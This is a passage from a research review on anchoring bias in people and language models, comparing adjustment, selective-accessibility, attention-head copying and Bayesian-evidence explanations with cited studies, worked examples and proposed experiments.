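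The other pair of questions in that experiment has the same problem, because the estimates again rose with the absolute value of the anchor. Students who had compared Aristotle's year of birth with 600 BC gave an average of 1772.5 for Kant's, while those who had compared it with 90 BC gave 1735.5. The Brandenburg Gate questions are better evidence against numeric priming, because all their anchors were positive and only the dimension changed.

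### Scale distortion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how people use the response scale, while their impression of the target stays the same. In Bahník's example, after someone has thought about 800 m, smaller values seem even smaller, so the person picks a larger number to express the same impression of the Eiffel Tower's height.

Their evidence includes a study in which an anchor had a similar influence on estimates of a camera's price whether people had compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. Selective accessibility has difficulty explaining this, because facts about a GPS device should be little help in pricing a camera. But the Brandenburg Gate result is hard to explain by scale distortion, because height and width are both in metres, and an anchor that distorts the use of metres should affect both.

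Bahník tested whether scale distortion could explain anchoring when other questions separate the comparison from the estimate. A device like a slot machine produced random numbers from 1 to 1,000, and 512 participants compared each number, in metres, with the size of a different object. They estimated the 13 sizes, in the same order, only after making all 13 comparisons. Twelve other questions in metres therefore came between each comparison and its estimate, and each should have distorted the scale again. Even so, raising an object's own anchor from 1 to 1,000 raised its estimate by about 234 m. The previous object's anchor had no clear effect (about 18 m).

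Numeric priming does not explain the result well either, because the most recent numbers had so little influence. Participants could still have had the facts they recalled during the comparison in mind when they made their estimates. They could also have remembered the anchor itself and adjusted from it.

### Signs of both mechanisms in eye movements

In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded people's eyes while they made estimates. They reasoned that adjustment takes effort, which widens the pupils and reduces blinking, and that selective accessibility should make visual search faster and more directed.

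In the first experiment, 97 participants from Tsinghua University answered general-knowledge questions, estimated the prices of products from pictures and reviews, and estimated quantities in visual displays. When they saw an anchor, their eyes jumped about 17% more often on the price questions and 18% more often on the quantity questions, and they spent less time looking at the relevant areas. Pupil size was only weak evidence of extra effort, and only on the price questions. In the second experiment, 31 people answered general-knowledge questions with anchors at several distances from the true value. More distant anchors were associated with wider pupils, less blinking, slower answers and lower confidence.

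Yu and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms operate, but their evidence for selective accessibility is indirect. They excluded general-knowledge questions from the first experiment's eye-movement analysis because these offered nothing to search visually, so the result does not cover facts recalled from memory. Participants with an anchor had also already seen the material during the comparison, which alone could make a second look quicker. The evidence would be stronger if high anchors drew people's eyes to details that suggest a high price, and low anchors to details that suggest a low one.

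The second experiment better supports adjustment because effort increased with the distance to cover, although the extra effort may simply reflect surprise at a remote anchor. Yu and colleagues also treat the larger gap between estimates and more distant anchors as evidence of adjustment, but that gap would appear even if people ignored the anchor and gave the same answer every time.

### What the account means for a language model

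For selective accessibility to explain anchoring in a model, the anchor must change which stored facts about the target the model draws on, and those facts must cause the shift in its estimate. For example, after reading that a slot machine stopped on 114, a model estimating a pelican's weight might draw more on the bird's huge bill and wingspan and less on its light, air-filled bones, and so give a higher estimate.

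A model can carry such facts from the comparison to the estimate, because attention can read the internal states computed while answering "Higher" or "Lower" when the model produces its number. Attention reads only earlier text, so the order of the prompt limits where the anchor could change these facts. In the comparative prompts of SynAnchors, the question about avocados comes before the anchor, so the anchor can affect only what the model computes after first reading the question, including its reading of the repeated question. In the incidental prompts, the anchor comes first, so it can affect the model's first reading of "pelican".

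Huang and colleagues suggest that selective accessibility "may offer a partial analogy" for anchoring in models, though they don't assume that people and models share the same underlying process. They note that the human theory relies on automatic activation instead of deliberate correction, and that models also show anchoring without explicit reasoning. Using causal tracing, they found that the words "higher" and "lower" in the prompt affect the model's output, which they interpret as a shallow form of selective accessibility centred on the anchor.

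Sensitivity to those two words is weak evidence that the anchor changes which facts the model recalls. Both words appear in the prompt whether the anchor is high or low, so they cannot by themselves explain why the estimates differ. The model would also need to read them under any of the competing explanations. It could use them to identify the number as a candidate answer, and might then adjust from the number, copy it, or treat it as a hint. The tracing measured shifts in next-token probabilities, which can occur even when the model draws on the same facts.

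Two other features of the work fit the analogy poorly. Huang and colleagues find no high-level shift in meaning in the later layers, but drawing on different facts about avocados would seem to be such a shift. They also chose questions that models were unlikely to know much about. Mussweiler and colleagues report that people show more anchoring when they have more information about the target during the comparison, because they then have more facts to select from. If models worked this way, a better test would use questions on which a model knows many facts that point in different directions.

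### How to test for changed retrieval

Researchers could run the car-price experiment on a language model by measuring word probabilities instead of reaction times. They could ask whether a German car costs more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then have the model continue the sentence "A typical German car is a" and check whether the higher anchor makes "Mercedes" more likely and "Volkswagen" less likely. To rule out a mere association between large sums and expensive brands, they could use the same anchors in a question about something else, such as the price of a house. If selective recall explains the shift, these anchors should not change the probabilities of the car brands.

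For a question like the one about avocados, the model could write down what it knows about the crop's water use after seeing a high anchor, a low anchor or no anchor. Raters who had not seen the anchor would then judge whether each fact suggests a high or a low figure. The facts should contain no numbers, since the model could have copied them from the anchor. It would also help to leave out the model's own answer of "Higher" or "Lower", because the model might select facts to justify that answer.

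Even if the model writes different facts after the high and low anchors, those facts may not cause the shift in its estimates. To test whether they do, researchers could copy the facts from each condition into new prompts that contain no anchor. Suppose the model originally estimated 9 billion cubic metres after the high anchor and 5 billion after the low one. If it now answers 8 billion and 6 billion, the facts are enough to produce half of the original gap. If it answers 7 billion both times, the facts don't produce the gap.

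The facts a model lists when asked may differ from those it uses when it answers immediately. To study immediate answers, researchers could use activation patching to swap the states at the words naming the target between a high-anchor run and a low-anchor run. If each estimate moves toward the other run's anchor, they would then need to test whether the swapped states contain facts about the target or only the anchor number.

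Questions with no number in the answer would help rule out numeric priming and scale distortion. If the anchor of 114 changed which facts about pelicans the model draws on, the model should also become more likely to answer that a pelican is heavier than a swan. If the anchor only made certain numbers more likely, or changed how the model uses kilograms, its answer to the swan question should stay the same.

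## Attention to and copying of numbers in the prompt

The copying account applies the idea of numeric priming to language models, and it explains anchoring without relying on what the model knows about the thing being estimated. When a model reads "The slot machine stopped on 114." and then a question about a pelican's weight, some attention heads carry information about the token 114 to the position where the answer will appear. That information raises the logit of 114, and perhaps the logits of numbers that the model represents as similar.

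An attention head that copies works in two separate steps, giving a high weight to an earlier token and then raising that token's logit. It can also raise the logits of related tokens. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on such heads, describes one that attends to "perfect" and mostly makes that word more likely to come next, but also gives a smaller boost to "super", "absolute" and "pure".

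### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best understood copying heads. They continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) first described them in small models. If 114 is a single token, an induction head reading the prompt "The slot machine stopped on 114. The lift stopped on" would make 114 more likely as the next token.

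1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies information from the token just before it. The state at 114 now records that the previous token was "on".
2. In a later layer, at the final "on", the induction head gives most of its weight to positions that follow an earlier "on". Here that is the position of 114.
3. The induction head raises the logit of 114, so the model is more likely to say that the lift stopped on 114 too.

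The process needs two layers because the state at 114 initially contains no information about "on" (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). It works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

The pelican prompt has no such repetition. Nothing in "What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" matches the words before 114, so a strict induction head should not attend to the anchor. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) propose that large models also have looser induction heads, which respond to similar contexts and promote similar tokens. Such a head might match the end of the question to "stopped on", since a number follows both. But their evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and they did not study estimates.

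### Contextual entrainment

A model can also copy a token without any matching context. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a token becomes more likely as an answer simply because it has appeared in the prompt. They call this contextual entrainment. They measured a token's logit after a question alone, then after the same question with some text in front of it. In one example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside makes "Promotion" a more likely answer, although it is not a colour.

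The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and in all four Llama models tested. Without the extra text, the distracting tokens usually had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and adding the text could increase these by a factor of 10 to 100. Meaning still affected the size of the increase. False statements, such as "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece, had a stronger effect than true ones.

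Increases of this size would not move most estimates far if they applied only to the anchor. Suppose 114 kg starts with a probability of 0.0001 and the model's other answers average 10 kg. A hundredfold increase brings that probability to 0.01, which raises the average by about 1 kg and leaves the median unchanged. The same mechanism has more effect when the anchor is already a plausible answer. If 79 has a probability of 0.05 as Gandhi's age at death, multiplying its odds by ten raises the probability to 0.34.

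Entrainment can also change which answer a model gives. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a true statement about one thing before a question about another, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version.

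### Switching off the heads

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set its output to zero. They then used a training procedure to search for a small set of heads whose removal most favoured the correct answer over the distracting one. They found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total, for questions about capital cities, and from about 3% to 11% for other kinds of question.

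| Capital-city questions | Distracting token's logit, question alone | Distracting token's logit, with context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | 4.24 |
| 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | 0.14 |

Switching off the 36 heads removed nearly all of the increase and had little effect on the model's other abilities. But the correct capital had the highest logit in all four conditions. Its average lead was 7.69, which corresponds to odds of about 2,200 to 1, even with every head on and the distracting context present. Copying can therefore have a clear effect inside a model without changing its answer.

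Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of question and concluded that the heads are specific to the task, but later work suggests that many of them are shared across tasks. Liu and Chu repeated the search for whole sentences in six models and picked out the heads that at least half of their 16 searches had selected, which made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Normally, a sentence's appearance in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely on average. Switching off the shared heads reduced this factor to about 3, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it.

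In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) ran several searches, each for a set of 80 attention heads. One search used a mixture of 19 kinds of question, and the others each used a single kind. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-kind search. Switching off the mixed set worked slightly better on average than switching off the set found for that kind of question. The main results also held in a Mistral and a Qwen model.

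If a model has general-purpose copying heads, they could also copy an anchor. But none of these experiments involved a numerical estimate, so whether the same heads cause anchoring is an open question. The search method also selects heads by their effect on the answer, not by how they produce that effect. A selected head could be copying the distracting word or helping another component use it.

It is also unclear whether copying should grow or shrink as models improve. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Putting a random word in the prompt raised that word's logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. For false statements about the subject of the question, the increase fell from 9.69 to 2.30. A slot machine's number is more like a random word than a false statement,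 so by this pattern larger models should copy it more. But the model families date from 2023, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards.

Liu and Chu tested newer model families and found that exact copying of opinion statements weakened with model size, but larger models gave a bigger boost to new statements that resembled one in the prompt. If numbers behave the same way, a larger model would be less likely to repeat 114 but more likely to drift towards similar values.

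### Numbers similar to the anchor

The account depends on that kind of drift because many anchored estimates lie between the anchor and the model's usual answer. A model that answers 10 kg without an anchor and 15 kg after seeing 114 has not copied 114. Part of the explanation may be that some models write numbers one digit at a time, so copying the first digit of 114 would favour every answer that begins with 1, including 15. This can't explain the shift in models such as Llama-3, which has single tokens for most numbers up to 1,000. For copying to explain the shift in those models, it must also raise the logits of numbers similar to the anchor, and its effect depends on which numbers those are.

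Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Differences in size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings. The number of single-digit edits needed to turn one number into the other accounted for 21%, and the two measures together accounted for 73%. These results suggest that the numbers most similar to 114 include 113 and 115, but also 14 and 914, which each differ from it by one digit.

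Models' internal states show a similar mixture. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the distance between their states for two numbers follows the numbers' ratio more closely than their difference, so the states for 10 and 20 are about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models from different families also represent numbers with similar combinations of repeating waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, has the same value for 104, 114 and 124.

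Suppose a copying head raises the logits of numbers closer to the anchor, 114, adding 0.5 for each doubling towards it. The table shows the effect on a made-up model that considers four possible weights for a pelican.

| | 5 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 40 kg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the anchor | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 13.0 kg |
| Added to the logit | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | – |
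| Probability after 114 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 16.5 kg |

The average rises by 3.5 kg although the model never answers 114. Copying can therefore produce a compromise, if its effect extends far from the anchor. But this flexibility makes the account harder to test, because a smooth shift like this one could also come from weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Adding to an answer's logit multiplies its probability before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and Bayes' rule also multiplies and then rescales.

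*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models can copy meaning as well as exact tokens. It identifies some attention heads that copy single tokens and others that copy whole words or concepts. When 32 of the token-copying heads were disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The numerical equivalent would be to carry forward "a bit over a hundred" instead of 114, though this is only an analogy because the study used words.

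A model may also represent a number's size without using it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted a simple formula to the internal states of Mistral-7B. It recovered the size of numbers with a typical error of 2.3% in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. Yet when asked which number is larger in pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, this and similar models chose correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Cacioli altered the part of the internal state that tracks size and found a clear effect on comparisons only in early layers, although the logarithmic pattern was strongest in later ones. Orderly number representations make copying to nearby values possible, but they don't show that it happens.

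Copying has more difficulty explaining anchoring in multiple-choice questions. Owusu and colleagues show that anchors shift answers even when the model replies with only the letter of an option. Raising the logit of 114 has no direct effect on the logit of the letter C. Besides repeating a token, the model would have to match the anchor to the option that contains it, or to nearby options, and then raise the logit of the corresponding letter. Attention heads may be able to do this.

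### Does reading in order make anchoring unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the much stronger claim that anchoring follows from the way language models process text. Their theorem about anchoring assumes that attention weights are never negative, that at least one position gives some weight to an earlier one, and that no position can attend to later text. Almost every current language model meets all three conditions.

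From these assumptions, Wu and colleagues conclude that when an anchor comes before a question, the estimate must carry some information about the anchor. They express this as

I(estimate; anchor | question) ≥ I_min > 0.

The quantity on the left, conditional mutual information, measures how much the estimate reveals about the anchor to someone who already knows the question. It is zero if the anchor makes no difference to the estimate. The proof splits the model's internal state at the question into what it would have been without the anchor and what attention adds from the anchor. According to the proof, the estimate must depend on the anchor because attention adds something in at least one layer.

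The last step does not follow, because information can reach an internal state without affecting the output. Later layers may not use it, or may cancel it out. A model that answered "10" to every prompt could satisfy both assumptions, even though no anchor would affect its answers.

Even if the theorem held, it would not establish anchoring, which Wu and colleagues define as an average estimate that rises when the anchor rises. Their inequality would also hold for a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor, or became more scattered without any change in the average. Their rough figure for the minimum amount of information, 3.2 nats for a typical model, is also too large. An experiment with one high and one low anchor can transmit at most 0.69 nats about which anchor the model saw, the same amount of information as the result of a fair coin toss.

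The conclusion fails most clearly when a model has learned the answer well. When asked how many days there are in a week, a model may give 7 a logit so far above all others that an anchor of 114 changes the probabilities only slightly, if at all. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer is then 7 with or without the anchor. The theorem doesn't show how much learning the answer protects a model from anchors in practice, so experiments are needed to measure it.

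Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B. They adapted 20 questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman and gave each model 200 trials. The anchor appeared in one of the eight sentences of a passage, and the others gave background information. Anchors affected estimates more when they came earlier. An exponential decline fitted the average results better than a straight line did (R² of 0.89 versus 0.74). The paper lists overall rates for six of the models, which showed anchoring in 38% to 51% of trials.

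One proposed explanation for the advantage of early anchors is that early tokens receive more total attention, since more positions come after them. But the proof that earlier tokens must receive more attention leaves out part of the sum. The total includes the attention each token gives itself, and the first token gives itself a weight of 1 because nothing comes before it. Suppose that in a three-token text the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the first, while the third attends almost entirely to the second. The second token then receives about 1.9 in total and the first only about 1.1. Reading in order therefore does not guarantee early tokens an advantage, which depends on what a model has learned.

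The position effect is still a useful finding, but it has several possible explanations. An early anchor can influence how a model processes all the background sentences that follow, as selective accessibility would require. The model might also treat the anchor more like part of the question's subject when it opens the passage. Wu and colleagues average the shifts over all the questions, so their results do not show whether anchoring persists on questions that a model can answer confidently.

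### How to test whether copying is enough

If copying is responsible, an anchor should shift the estimate even when it has no connection to the question, and its position and repetition should matter. Suppose an attention head gives 5% of its weight to a single occurrence of 114. If the prompt contains 114 three times and each occurrence attracts attention equally strongly, their combined share rises to about 14%. Repeating the slot-machine sentence gives no new information about pelicans, so a larger shift after three mentions would be easier to explain by copying than by a change in the model's representation of pelicans.

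The most specific prediction of copying is a peak in the answers at exactly 114, the anchor, above its neighbours 113 and 115. If the model instead adjusts or revises its belief, there is no particular reason to expect 114 to be more likely than those neighbours. If copying also favours numbers written with similar digits, 914 should gain more probability than 903, although 903 is slightly closer to 114. Some numbers may be more likely than others even without the anchor, so researchers would need to compare each number's probability with and without the anchor in the prompt.

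Writing the anchor in words would help distinguish the two kinds of copying. If the slot machine stops on "one hundred and fourteen" and the model must answer in digits, heads that copy meaning could directly raise the probability of 114, but heads that copy exact tokens could not. If the anchor shifts estimates as much in words as in digits, that would count against simple token copying. A much weaker effect would support it.

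Researchers could test what the heads that attend to the anchor carry by transferring their output into a different prompt. They would record the output after "The slot machine stopped on 114." and the question about a pelican's weight, then add it to a run in which the model estimates the length of a film in minutes and the prompt has no anchor. If the heads carry the number itself, 114 should become more likely as the length of the film. If they carry a revised idea of how heavy pelicans are, the film estimate should hardly change. Switching off the heads is a less informative test, because attention has to deliver the number under every account.

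If 114 became more likely, that would show that the heads move the number, but later layers could still use it as a starting point or as evidence. Copying is the whole explanation only if the heads' direct effect on the logits of 114 and similar numbers accounts for the full shift in the pelican estimate. Researchers could test this by letting the heads affect the final logits directly while blocking their output from all later layers.

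## The anchor treated as evidence, and where the four accounts disagree

Numbers in ordinary text are usually related to what comes next. If a shop sells a DVD drive for $30, for example, that price is a useful clue to what the shop paid for it. A model trained to predict such text does better if it uses earlier numbers to predict later ones. According to the evidence account, anchoring happens because the model uses the anchor in the same way, as information about the answer, and combines it with what it learned in training.

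Models respond to relevance in general. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that relevant context changed answers more than irrelevant context did in Pythia models, a family with up to 12 billion parameters. Models can also trust context too much. In *ClashEval* (2024), when a model's own answer was right and the context was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the context was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time. However, a passage that answers the question is a much better reason to change an estimate than a number from a slot machine.

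### What listeners assume about a question

The human version of the account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant. Bless, Strack and Schwarz, in *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures*, argue that people in experiments expect the same of the experimenter. Someone who asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles has presumably chosen 3,000 for a reason.

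The essay *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* illustrates this with aliens who ask a captive whether their "Hivemind Drive" is more or less than 40 million years old, and then ask for its age. The captive knows nothing else about the drive, so it would be foolish to ignore the 40 million. On this view, people in anchoring experiments go wrong mainly because they expect better anchors. Few would expect to be asked whether Mount Everest, which is 29,000 feet high, is higher than 2,000 feet.

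In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) tested whether people consider who supplies a number. They asked 112 people what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. Some read that the price came from a major retailer, and others read that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops.

| Source of the price | Estimated cost after $30 | Estimated cost after $29.75 |
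|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $21.80 | $25.05 |
| Computer program | $22.40 | $21.65 |

When the price came from the retailer, lowering it by 25 cents raised the average estimate by more than $3. The size of the number can't explain that increase. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people expect a human communicator, but not a program, to be precise only when the precision means something. The experiment shows that people consider a number's source, but not that they treat random numbers as evidence, because a retail price is relevant to a retailer's costs whoever reports it.

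Another of their experiments shows that evidence can push an estimate away from the anchor. Students estimated the shooting percentage of the basketball player ranked 108th in the league. Those who saw no anchor guessed 42% on average, while those who had read that the player ranked fifth made about 50% of his shots guessed about 33%. If even one of the best players makes only half his shots, a much lower-ranked player presumably makes far fewer. Copying 50, or adjusting down from it and stopping too soon, should have produced estimates above 42%.

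### Combining a prior with a report

Bayes' rule determines how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Suppose a model's own knowledge suggests an answer of 40, and it reads the anchor, 70, as somebody's report of the true value. If the uncertainty in both follows a normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × prior + w × anchor,

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + report variance).

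The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and the report 30, the variances are 100 and 900, so w is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70, or 43. The same report would have more influence if the prior had a larger standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the anchor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 43 |
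| 30 | 0.50 | 55 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 69.7 |

When a model has almost no prior information about a quantity, its estimate approaches the anchor, and repeating the anchor is sensible. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, whose estimates were unaffected by anchors for facts it had learned but nearly matched the anchors for invented quantities.

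The formula depends on the model's confidence, whether or not the model is correct. This fits an observation by Owusu and colleagues that models can resist anchors when confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when unsure but accurate.

If a high and a low anchor seem equally reliable, w is also the anchoring index. With the first prior in the table, an anchor of 10 gives an estimate of 37, and the index is (43 − 37) ÷ (70 − 10), or 0.1. We can therefore calculate the implied reliability of an anchor from its index. The index of 0.36 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment would mean that people treated the wheel as a report with a standard deviation only about 1.3 times that of their own knowledge of the United Nations, though hardly anyone would say a wheel is that reliable.

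A model that weighs evidence gives more weight to more reliable information. A single index can't distinguish such a model from one that always moves a fixed share of the way to any number. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested whether the weight changes with reliability in nine models. The models estimated lengths, positions, distances and durations under varied conditions, such as with blurred images. When an image is blurred, a model that follows Bayes' rule should rely less on the image and more on what it expects from earlier trials.

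More accurate models generally showed stronger signs of Bayesian behaviour, but GPT-5 Mini, which had perfect accuracy on text, combined text and images inefficiently. All of this information was relevant to the task, so Ma and colleagues show that models can weigh useful evidence, but not whether they weigh an irrelevant number the same way.

If a model takes the anchor for a report and its probabilities reflect its beliefs, Bayes' rule also implies that those probabilities should become more concentrated. In the second row of the table, the standard deviation falls from 30 to about 21 because the report adds information. A model that copied the anchor in some runs and ignored it in others would instead produce two clusters of answers, near 40 and at 70.

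### When the number is random

A random number is like a report with an infinite standard deviation, so w is 0 and the estimate should stay at 40 whatever the anchor is. If the prompt makes clear that a number is random and the model's estimate still shifts, sound use of evidence can't explain the shift. The model may, for example, be copying the anchor or adjusting from it, or it may have learned to give nearby numbers some weight and fail to use the prompt's information about their source.

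Psychologists have tried to rule out the evidence account by telling participants that the anchors are random. Mussweiler and colleagues advise experimenters to stress that a device like a wheel of fortune selected the anchors, so that participants don't read them as hints. Wilson and colleagues argue that conversational rules can't be the whole explanation, since even clearly uninformative anchors affect people's judgments.

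Their own second study supports this. They gave students an identification number between 1928 and 1935, described as randomly chosen, and asked how many physicians the local phone book listed. Estimates tended to be higher when the students had to pay more attention to the number, for example by checking whether it was above 1920 instead of noting the colour of its ink. Of the students with a number, 79% said it had not affected their answer, yet their average estimate was 322, compared with 221 in the control group. People who had deliberately used the number as a clue would probably have said so, although people could also make an inference without noticing.

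Larger reviews suggest randomness does weaken anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that anchors typically shift judgments by about 0.8 standard deviations, but the effect is smaller or absent for random numbers, incidental anchors and anchors from a different dimension. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which less informative anchors had smaller effects. But cognitive load increased anchoring, which is easier to explain by insufficient adjustment than by a reasonable use of evidence.

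Anchoring may depend on whether people can see that the number is random. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* compares several studies of what people would pay or accept for goods. A well-known 2003 study found large effects from the last two digits of people's social security numbers, but two later studies that rolled dice in front of participants found none. The evidence account would explain the difference if people suspected that the social security digits meant something. The dice studies also asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, so the dice may not be the reason for the difference.

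Other results contradict this explanation. The essay cites an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which about 34% of participants said they had thought such digits were informative. If the explanation were right, the correlation between digits and answers should have been stronger among these people than among the rest, but it was four times weaker. Ioannidis (2023), in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, expected that telling people more about how the anchor had been produced would weaken its effect, but found that it strengthened it. This may be because a longer description draws more attention to the number, which also increased anchoring in the experiment with identification numbers.

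### Doubting that the number is random

Defenders of the evidence account can reply that a model may have good reason to doubt a prompt that calls a number random. Experimenters do make false claims of this kind. In the mock quiz by Wilson and colleagues, the slips reading 1,930 supposedly came from a bag holding a wide range of numbers. A model could even improve its estimates by giving some weight to a number described as random. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented some anchors as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, although each was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5.

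Even a model that doubts the number is random should shift its estimate less than it would for a genuine report. In the example with a prior of 40 and a standard deviation of 30, a genuine report of 70 raises the estimate to 55. If the model thinks there is a 20% chance that the supposedly random number is such a report, its estimate should be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 55, or 43, which is a shift of 3 instead of 15. The label "random" would make no difference only if the model were certain that the label was false.

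This reply is harder to apply to the slot machine and the pelican, because even a rigged slot machine's output is not evidence of a bird's weight. The model would have to treat it as possible that the prompt's writer chose 114 with the pelican in mind.

A weaker version of the evidence account is that training on ordinary text taught the model to give weight to any nearby number, whatever its source. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how the model produces the effect, which could still be by copying the number. To be distinguishable from the copying account, the evidence account has to predict that the anchor's weight depends on what the number means and where it came from.

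### What each account predicts

The table shows what the four accounts predict on five questions. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least two accounts share, so confirming it doesn't distinguish between those accounts.

The question about prior knowledge is the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because Bayesian reasoning, adjustment and copying all predict a smaller effect when the answer is better known. Anchors affect guesses about the number of babies born per day, which few people know, more than guesses about the distance from San Francisco to New York. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* presents this difference as a sign of Bayesian reasoning, but the other two accounts predict it too. The finding by Wilson and colleagues that 1,930 influenced only students who knew little about the United Nations also fits all three.

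Relevance is a better test, though mainly of whether the evidence account is wrong. If a number's source makes no difference, that counts strongly against the account. A larger effect from relevant numbers is less decisive, because the other accounts can be adapted to explain it. A relevant number may be more likely to become a starting point or to prompt a comparison, and attention heads may give more weight to a number whose context resembles the question.

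| Question | Adjustment | Selective accessibility | Copying | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the anchor's relevance matter? | No, once the anchor is the starting point* | No, once the model has compared the anchor with the target* | No, if attention heads pick up the number either way* | Yes; a number the model believes to be random should have no effect |
| Does prior knowledge matter? | Yes; adjustment ends closer to the truth when the plausible range is narrow* | Exact knowledge prevents the effect, but partial knowledge can strengthen it | Yes; a well-learned answer keeps its lead over the anchor* | Yes; a confident prior leaves less weight for the anchor* |
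| What should researchers see inside the model? | Early states favour the anchor, and later ones favour values farther from it | The anchor changes which facts about the target the model draws on, and those facts shift the estimate | Attention heads carry the number itself and directly raise its logit and those of similar numbers | Information about the number's source controls how much the anchor changes the model's estimate |
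| Does more reasoning help? | Yes; it allows more steps away from the anchor* | Only if it brings up facts that don't fit the anchor | Not reliably; written working may repeat the anchor or add competing numbers | Yes, if the model recalls more about the target or recognises that the anchor is irrelevant* |
| Does considering the opposite help? | Yes, if it prompts further adjustment* | Yes; it brings up facts that don't fit the anchor* | Little, and it may backfire if the model repeats the anchor | Yes, if it gives the model reasons to trust the anchor less* |

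## Whether the anchor's relevance changes its pull

Of the four accounts, only the evidence account requires the source of a number to matter. Huang and colleagues provide a first indication of whether it does by testing 11 models on two kinds of prompt from the SynAnchors dataset. Comparative prompts present the anchor as a possible answer, while incidental prompts mention a number from something unrelated, such as a slot machine. The table shows the share of questions on which each model met the study's criteria for anchoring.

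| Model | Comparative anchors | Incidental anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% |

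Comparative anchors affected a larger share of questions than incidental ones in eight of the 11 models. The strongest models differ from the others mainly on incidental anchors. In GPT-4o and the two reasoning models, comparative anchors affected about a third of questions, not far below the 38.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but incidental anchors affected 5% to 15%, compared with 29.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence account would predict this if stronger models are better at recognising that an incidental number has no bearing on the question.

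The three models that show the reverse are weaker evidence than they look, because Huang and colleagues counted a question only if a model gave at least 30 usable answers in each condition, and small models often failed to. The published percentages imply that they counted 44 of the 60 comparative questions for Llama-3.2-1B, 26 for Falcon3-7B and just two for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose 50.0% is one question out of two. Only Llama-3.2-1B gives much reason to think that a model can be more sensitive to a slot machine than to a suggested answer. The measure for incidental anchors ignores direction, so even that result may reflect confusion at an odd opening sentence rather than a pull towards the number.

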